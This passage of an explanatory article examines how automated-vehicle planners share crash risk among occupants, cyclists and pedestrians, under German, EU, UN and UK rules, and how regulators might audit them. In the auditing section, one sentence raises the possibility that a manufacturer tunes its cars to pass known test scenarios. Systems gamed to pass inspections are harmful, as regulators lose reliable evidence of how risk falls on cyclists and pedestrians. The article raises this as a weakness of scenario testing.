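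His dissertation did not include a drive in a real vehicle. He planned next to put the ethical functions on EDGAR, a Volkswagen van that the Technical University of Munich has equipped for automated driving with a safety driver. On a test track with dummy cyclists and pedestrians, researchers could measure how much room the car leaves each dummy, how early it detects them and whether the planner finishes its calculations in time. They could not compare injury rates, because no research vehicle could drive far enough.

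## What the law requires and what vehicles on the road do

Robotaxis already carry passengers on public roads. Private fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in size in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (AFP, in The Korea Herald, June 2026). Official rules for such cars mostly concern the total danger they create. Fewer concern who bears it, and some of those are only advice.

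### Advice from ethics commissions

In 2017, an expert group appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 ethical guidelines on automated driving. Geisslinger picks out four that matter for a planner: designers should prevent dilemmas from arising; people take priority over animals and property; nobody may offset human lives against one another or sacrifice bystanders; and nobody may rank people by characteristics such as age and gender.

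The commission defines a dilemma as a situation in which the car has to cause one of two evils that must not be weighed against each other. Geisslinger argues that his planner satisfies the first guideline because it applies the same rules for sharing risk in every situation, so it never encounters a dilemma in this sense. This argument is weak because, under the guideline, designers should prevent such situations, and when one occurs, the planner's formula still weighs the two evils against each other.

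The commission lets programmers minimise the number of victims, but only if the programming reduces every individual road user's risk to the same extent. Geisslinger says his risk assessment meets this condition. In his simulations, the Munich planner caused less harm to every group than the standard planner, but the reductions differed: 23% for the car's occupants, 51% for people in other vehicles and 81% for vulnerable road users. Compared with the selfish planner, it left the occupants and the people in other vehicles worse off. Whether it meets the condition therefore depends on which planner it replaces and how literally we read "the same extent".

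A literal reading would also conflict with one of the 20 recommendations that a European Commission expert group published in 2020, which is to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. If a planner cut everyone's risk by the same percentage, a cyclist who had been in ten times as much danger as a passenger would still be in ten times as much danger. The group also recommends managing dilemmas through principles of risk distribution, which is close to what the Munich planner is designed to do, but it does not say which principles to use or how much each should count.

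### Binding rules in Germany and the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding. It sets the conditions for type approval, the official permission that a manufacturer needs for a vehicle model, and covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Geisslinger takes four requirements from it:

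- The system must be able to detect the risk of a collision with other road users.
- If a risk to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics.
- The system must not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of those inside.
- Its strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should take people's vulnerability into account.

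The EU rules follow similar German legislation. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act also forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when the car can't avoid endangering someone's life.

The third requirement rules out a selfish planner, at least one designed to give its occupants priority. It does not help a designer choose between the total-risk, equality and maximin rules, because none of them does this. The ban on personal characteristics is narrower than the German commission's advice. As Geisslinger quotes the ban, it applies when a risk to life is unavoidable, so it doesn't clearly forbid a planner from using age to estimate harm in ordinary traffic.

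The regulation also limits the amount of risk, but only overall. The original 2022 text calls a risk unreasonable if "the overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users" is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose that human drivers seriously injure 60 vehicle occupants and 40 people outside over a certain distance. An automated fleet that seriously injured 20 occupants and 60 people outside over the same distance would stay within the limit because the total would fall from 100 to 80, even though injuries to people outside would rise by half. The third requirement might not prevent this, because the injuries could result from poor pedestrian detection rather than from programming that puts occupants first.

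The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the change removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The amendment's recitals, which Europalov reproduces, also mention adapting several definitions to the United Nations framework. The definition of unreasonable risk may be among them, so anyone relying on it would need to check the consolidated text.

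### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for identical rules on automated driving under two international agreements. Under one of them, signed in 1958, countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the new regulation will count as adopted under that agreement unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in late 2026, and officials expected it to take effect in January 2027.

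The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which leaves more discretion to each country. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the rules, and gives written notice if it decides it can't. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

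Under the January draft that Sidley describes, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that any remaining risk is below an "unreasonable" level, for which the draft sets no numerical threshold. Its behavioural requirements are similarly general. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The requirement to mitigate severity is clear enough when the car can only brake, since braking makes the crash milder for everyone. It doesn't settle what the car should do when it could hit either a truck or a cyclist, because hitting the truck may be worse for the car's occupants and hitting the cyclist may be worse for the cyclist.

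The UN regulation also uses a human benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal from May on how to explain the benchmark. Manufacturers would have to show how they determine that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They could compare it with a model of such a driver or base the comparison on behaviour. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark, "careful and competent human drivers".

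The choice of method could greatly affect cyclists. If a manufacturer compares total injuries, lower risk to passengers can mask higher risk to cyclists. A benchmark based on how much room a careful driver would leave when passing a cyclist protects cyclists directly because it applies to each manoeuvre.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Does it limit risk overall or per person? |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Advice | Per person, as a condition for minimising casualties |
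| European expert group, 2020 | Advice | Neither, but it asks for inequalities in vulnerability to be redressed |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Binding in Germany | Neither in its rule on personal characteristics |
| EU type approval | Binding in the EU | Overall, with a ban on putting occupants first |
| UN rules, 1958 agreement | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Overall |
| UN rules, 1998 agreement | Each country decides on adoption | Overall |
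| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Act of Parliament | Overall, through a human benchmark |

None of these texts contains a number that an engineer could enter as the maximum acceptable risk.

### Permitted risk

Under the long-standing German legal doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*), creating a risk is not in itself negligent if the activity is socially useful and the person takes the care the law expects. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and pays attention still puts pedestrians at risk. If a child runs out and the driver can't stop in time, the doctrine helps explain why the driver did nothing unlawful.

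In an October 2026 paper, Keiichi Ito argues that this arrangement was always lopsided. According to Legal Theory Blog, he thinks society accepted the risk of motor traffic for its own benefit but left individual drivers to carry almost the whole burden of the resulting accidents. People tolerated this partly because fault-based liability was convenient and partly because they tend to blame individuals. Ito considers the arrangement untenable once software drives, because no driver's judgement contributes to the crash.

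One proposal would treat accidents in autonomous driving as legally justified, although no statute yet provides such a justification. The public authorities that approve and supervise the technology would be liable for the accidents, and manufacturers would pay into a fund modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

This would give an authority a reason to care how a planner distributes risk, since the authority would be liable for the injuries. It could also weaken the manufacturer's reason to care. If every company paid the same amount per car, one that moved risk from its passengers to cyclists would please its customers at no extra cost. To prevent this, each company's contribution would have to rise with the harm its cars do to people outside them. The doctrine can make a certain level of danger lawful, but it doesn't determine what share of that danger would be fair for a cyclist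 to bear.

### What companies disclose

By 2023, many companies, including Waymo and Cruise, were publishing reports on their safety concepts, which Geisslinger notes was largely voluntary. Such a report can describe years of testing without revealing how the planner weighs risk to a passenger against risk to a cyclist. To explain that, a company would have to say whether its software estimates a separate risk for each person, how much the occupants' risk counts, and what the car does when no trajectory passes its safety checks.

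In 2023, Geisslinger knew of no earlier decision-making algorithm, from industry or research, that addressed ethics on the basis of the official guidelines. A company could have had one without publishing it, or developed one since, so his statement doesn't show how the robotaxis now on the road weigh risk to their occupants against risk to other people.

During EU approval, the authorities could ask about the weights in the cost function. The manufacturer has to submit its acceptance criteria, describe its safety concept and explain how it determined the logic of the system. The weights would fall under these requirements, although the requirements don't mention them. The public might not see the answer. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that Waymo has marked much of the data it reports to California as confidential, including where its cars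 stop away from the kerb and for how long. Hatlestad is a climate campaigner who opposes the spread of robotaxis, and these data concern blocked streets rather than cost functions.

She says that Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants, so anyone seriously injured in a collision would be outside it. If its planner still counted risk to an occupant, the car might pass closer to a cyclist to keep away from a truck. A robotaxi can't count the people in other vehicles, but it should be able to detect whether it is carrying a passenger. Setting occupant risk to zero on empty trips would be a simple change, and a company could announce it without disclosing anything else about its planner.

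### The objection that such choices never arise

Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in autonomous driving. He argues that, in theory, a car should never get into a situation where it can't prevent an accident.

This goal is reasonable and resembles the German commission's first guideline, but it is too strong as a prediction. The drafters of the UN rules evidently expected some unavoidable collisions, since they included a requirement that covers them.

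Whether a car can avoid a crash also depends on how it was driving beforehand. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, and the car needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h it stops in about 6 metres. From 50 km/h it needs nearly 15, so it hits the child at about 32 km/h. A company could make the crash avoidable by having its cars slow down beside parked vans, but journeys would take longer. When the company sets the speed, it decides, long before any emergency, how much danger to children it will accept to save its passengers time, possibly without anyone describing this as an ethical decision.

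bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, makes the same point about spacing and braking, which determine how much risk the car imposes on whom. Twohig's argument, even if it were entirely right about emergencies, would only remove the need for crash algorithms such as Leben's. The car would still need a position in its lane.

The problems that Hatlestad lists also have little to do with trolley cases. Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they had illegally driven past stopped school buses. In May 2026, it took its cars off freeways nationwide because they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. According to Hatlestad, three of them later drove into another closure, and in November California barred the company from every freeway in the state. These failures show that a car can put other people at risk, particularly children and road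 workers, without facing a dilemma. Better weights would not have prevented the failures if the software misinterpreted the scene, so Twohig's colleagues have good reason to work on perception first.

### Computing time and learned planners

A company would have to speed up a planner like the Munich one before using it, because Geisslinger's prototype is too slow for real driving. By his measurements, one processor core could score about 90 candidate trajectories in 100 milliseconds with a conventional planner but only 37 with the full ethical assessment.

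Parallel computing and faster code should solve most of this, but designers might also save time by considering fewer trajectories. The planner might then never score the one that gives the cyclist the most room. Some companies' software may need more extensive changes. Many systems first choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and then plan a trajectory for it. The Munich planner makes both decisions together, so Geisslinger says it would have to replace those systems' whole planning stage.

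Learned planners are harder to inspect. In the Munich planner, an inspector can look up the weight on equality and change it. An end-to-end system, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, may have no separate estimate of anyone's risk and no weight to look up. How it distributes risk comes from its training, so a system that learned by imitating human drivers may pass cyclists as closely as they do. Geisslinger concludes that disclosure only works for software that people can interpret. Regulators are still working on end-to-end systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the topics for a UN working group that was due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

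Engineers could restore a maximum acceptable risk by adding a separate module that estimates each person's risk on the trajectory the learned system proposes and rejects the trajectory if anyone's risk exceeds that maximum. To distribute risk below the maximum, the module would need to choose from several proposed trajectories that differ in whom they endanger.

### Auditing what the cars do

Geisslinger sees two ways to check whether a company follows ethical requirements. The first is to make the company report how it meets them. A full report would include the code, which would help competitors, while a statement of values would protect trade secrets but be hard to verify. The second is to test the car in scenarios where different rules for sharing risk would lead to different behavior. Inspectors would not need to see the software, so this would also work for learned planners. But somebody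 would have to decide which results are acceptable, and a manufacturer that knew the scenarios could tune its cars to pass them.

At a meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative said the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs). UN News (2026) confirms that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and keep reporting on how their vehicles perform.

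Regulators could use this monitoring to check how risk is shared if they required separate injury figures for occupants, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but chance variation in small numbers would limit what they could learn. If human drivers covering the same distance would injure an average of 20 cyclists a year, an equally safe fleet would injure between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years. A planner that raised the danger to cyclists by a third would injure about 27 a year on average, so the increase could easily go unnoticed for a year or more.

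If manufacturers had to report how much room their cars leave when overtaking cyclists, along with the car's speed and the space left on the other side, an authority could see within weeks whether a software update had moved the cars closer to cyclists. A fleet may overtake thousands of cyclists a day, and the cars' sensors measure the gap each time. The authority could make the same comparison for a learned planner, and researchers could check the figures with a roadside camera.
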